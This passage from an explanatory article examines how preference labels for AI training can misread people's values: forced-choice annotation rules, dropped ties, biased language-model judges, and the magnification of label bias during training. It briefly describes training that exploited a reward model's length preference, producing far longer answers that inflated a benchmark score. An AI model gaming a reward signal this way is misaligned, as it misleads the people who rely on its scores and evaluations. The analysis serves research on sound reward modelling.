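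The proposed correction solves the equation for the true gap during training. With $\theta$ set to 5, it raised a very small language model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 53.3 to 60.4 per cent. Ties may not explain the gain. A $\theta$ of 5 implies that people would see two-thirds of equally good pairs as tied, but when two language models checked the dataset of more than 160,000 pairs for ties, one found 847 and the other 3,553. Either the models labelled too few pairs as ties, or the correction helped for another reason.

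*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, has a rule that does push annotators the same way. Annotators could rate one reply slightly better, better or much better than the other, but they could not rate the two as equal. The guidelines told those who saw a tie to slightly prefer the shorter reply. A learner that treats these labels as free choices could infer a preference for shorter replies that comes from the instructions.

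The rule evidently didn't dominate the data, because the preferred replies were longer on average in every part of the dataset. Its effect would be easiest to find among the "slightly better" labels. Annotators had to write a sentence or two explaining each choice, and these explanations could help identify ties.

Other instructions in the same guidelines work more like the orders in the Castro experiments. Annotators of programming replies had to assess whether the code contained enough comments. If their choices favour well-commented code, that may reflect what NVIDIA wanted rather than what programmers like. This is a problem for a researcher who uses the labels to study programmers' tastes, but not for a developer that wants a model to follow the guidelines.

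Annotators could not choose a tie, but some samples became ties when the researchers averaged three annotators' answers and rounded the result. The researchers left these samples out of reward model training. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* instead enters the first reply as both the chosen and the rejected one. The two entries always get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the record, not even that the two original replies were about equally good.

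### When both replies are bad

HelpSteer3 does let annotators reject both replies, with the option "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserve it for cases where both replies are so bad that picking a winner is pointless. If both replies could be improved but contain no critical error, the annotator still has to choose. Wang and colleagues removed every sample in which even one annotator used the option, so the remaining comparisons can't show how often annotators wanted to reject both.

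That rule could remove many samples even if annotators rarely use the option. If each annotator independently rejected 5 per cent of pairs, a sample with three annotators would have a 14 per cent chance of removal, and one with five annotators a 23 per cent chance. The rule would also remove the clearest evidence that people disliked everything on offer.

A language model may misread users when it builds profiles of them from choices between two bad replies. It could infer that a user who twice picked the shorter of two useless answers prefers short answers, when the user may want a good answer of any length. Such choices don't in themselves mislead a Bradley-Terry model, which learns only that one reply scored higher than the other.

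Studies can ask annotators better questions. To check the situations in PairPref, Lu and colleagues asked annotators to mark every acceptable reply out of four. Annotators could also mark none, which was kept separate from "uncertain". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave participants an "about the same" option.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking annotators' answers afterwards and divides them into four kinds: genuine preferences, preferences formed on the spot, answers from people who have no preference, and results of faulty measurement. It recommends excluding or down-weighting answers from people with no preference, and identifies them partly by low agreement when the same person answers again.

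Repeating the question would identify annotators who choose at random between equally good replies, but not those whose choices are constrained, because constrained choices can be perfectly consistent. Mara buys decaf every morning, and an annotator who follows the rule about shorter replies will follow it again when the question is repeated.

### When a biased judge writes the labels

A judge can also introduce the error when the records describe the constraint correctly. Suppose a developer is training an assistant to write notes about customers. For each case like Mara's, the judge reads the purchases and the menu, then chooses between two notes, "prefers decaf" and "only decaf was on sale". An accurate judge picks "prefers decaf" in the 30 per cent of cases where other details support it, while a biased judge picks it in 60 per cent of cases.

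| Source of the labels | Share that favour "prefers decaf" | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 30% | −0.85 |
| Accurate judge, 10% of labels flipped at random | 34% | −0.66 |
| Accurate judge, 25% of labels flipped at random | 40% | −0.41 |
| Half from each judge | 45% | −0.20 |
| Biased judge | 60% | 0.41 |

Random errors shrink the gap between the notes, but "only decaf was on sale" stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. The biased judge reverses the ranking if it produces more than two-thirds of the labels and the accurate judge produces the rest.

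Training an assistant on these scores can magnify the difference. The usual objective rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving away from the model it started as, and a number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. As Liu and colleagues explain in their paper on ties, the best solution has the form

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model writes the two notes equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value in their experiments. With the biased judge's gap of 0.41, the fully trained assistant would write "prefers decaf" 98 per cent of the time. With the accurate judge's gap of −0.85, it would do so about once in 5,000 cases. Training with a judge that errs somewhat too often can therefore produce an assistant that is nearly always wrong. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, so the effect would be smaller.

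Wang and colleagues measured a similar effect for length, though with labels from people rather than a biased judge. In the English parts of HelpSteer3, the preferred replies were 9 to 19 per cent longer than the rejected ones. On a benchmark, the reward model trained on those parts chose a concise correct reply over a concise wrong one 84.6 per cent of the time, but only 59.8 per cent when the wrong reply was long. A language model trained with that reward model then wrote answers 238 to 279 per cent longer than before.

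In the multilingual part of the dataset, the preferred replies were only 3.6 per cent longer than the rejected ones, and the model trained with that part's reward model wrote answers of roughly the same length as before. The two parts also differed in their prompts, annotators and languages, so the comparison doesn't prove that the length of the preferred replies caused the change. But it fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that training exploited a moderate preference for longer replies and made answers far longer than any in the data.

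Standard benchmarks did little to reveal the problem. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the score of the model with the much longer answers rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Some of the extra length may have been useful, so the higher score isn't necessarily wrong. However, if a judge that overinterprets purchases also graded the finished assistant, it would approve of notes that made the same mistake.

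This evidence shows that training can magnify a bias in the labels, but we can't use it to predict how much training would magnify correspondence bias, because a model can make almost any answer longer but can misread a constrained choice only when someone's behaviour comes up. A direct test would train two assistants on the same cases, one with labels from a judge with a large measured bias and the other with labels from a corrected judge, then give both new stories about constrained choices.

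Developers already use language models to label data on a large scale. Wang and colleagues describe two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose preferences came from GPT-4, and note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own replies. Those labels concern the quality of answers, but correspondence bias could more directly affect labels about what people value, such as the personas inferred from WildChat.

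### Teaching a model when to discount

One remedy is to add training cases in which the constraint matters. But if every added case is a forced choice, the model may learn to disregard all choices. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with misleading hints in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They gave language models questions with no hint, a wrong hint, a correct hint or irrelevant text. A small Llama model trained only on wrong hints became slightly better at resisting them, but its accuracy with correct hints collapsed.

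To solve this, the researchers trained on all four versions in equal numbers, keeping the question and pair of answers the same across versions. The share of correct answers that a wrong hint turned into errors fell from 35.0 to 16.3 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 31.5 to 20.6 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy didn't fall in any of the other versions. When the researchers used unmatched pairs instead, the results were much worse.

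A matching dataset for constrained choices would show the same purchase with a full menu, with a short menu and with an irrelevant detail, and would include cases where the customer refused to buy. This is harder to learn than Sun and colleagues' task because the right note about Mara changes with the menu, whereas the same answer is correct in every version of their data. Mao and colleagues' small reward model did badly on such reversals after ordinary training, so balanced data may not be enough for a model that gives too little weight to its prompt.

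### Which records would allow a correction?

If a log of past choices lists the options that were available, the learner can correct for the bias by comparing decaf with buying nothing and leaving out regular coffee. The list should include only options the customer could see, since the shopper with the peanuts never considered the cheaper packet.

A learner can use prices to separate taste from cost if the prices vary. Suppose A's true advantage is again 1, A costs £2 more than B, and each extra pound lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 1. Customers then choose A only 27 per cent of the time, and a learner that ignores prices infers that A's advantage is −1. When the prices are equal, customers choose A 73 per cent of the time. If the log includes both kinds of day, a learner that takes prices into account can estimate both A's advantage and the effect of each extra pound. If A always costs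 £2 more, the learner needs an outside estimate of that effect.

Economists use models to fill such gaps. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been very high and have changed little. The researchers modelled how people own and trade cars, inferred what drivers wanted under the existing taxes, and predicted what they would do under lower ones. This approach treats price as part of the explanation for a purchase, but its results depend on the model's assumptions about behaviour, and Skalse and Abate's warning applies to those assumptions.

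Developers should record who gave each instruction, whether people could refuse it, and any refusals, which the learner needs to estimate the pressure to comply. The equivalent records for labels are the annotation guidelines, every tie or rejection of both options, and whether a person or a language model judge made each choice and, if a judge, which one. A developer who later finds that a judge is biased can then remove or relabel its choices.

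### Whose values would be misread most?

The error would be largest for people who often can't get what they want and whose records don't show these constraints. Examples include people with little money, employees who follow company rules, patients on prescribed diets and people whose local shops stock fewer products.

Two hypothetical customers both prefer A to B by a gap of 1. The first finds A available and affordable on 95 per cent of her visits, the second on half of his. If a model treats all their purchases as free choices, it learns a gap of 0.82 for her and −0.55 for him. An assistant that keeps separate profiles would then recommend A to her and B to him, even though their tastes are identical.

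Pooling their data would hide the error in this case. If 80 per cent of the records came from customers like her and 20 per cent from customers like him, a single model would learn a gap of 0.53 and rank A first for everyone. That ranking is right only because both groups happen to prefer A. If the customers with fewer options had different tastes, the pooled model would mostly reflect the other customers' tastes. Personal profiles preserve such differences, but each profile has less data to offset the effect of that person's constraints.

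Correcting the log still leaves some inequality. After the learner drops the visits when A was out of reach, it keeps 95 of every 100 records for the first customer and 50 for the second, so its estimate of the second customer's tastes is less certain. For someone who could never get A, no records remain that compare it with B, so the assistant would have to ask which one they prefer.
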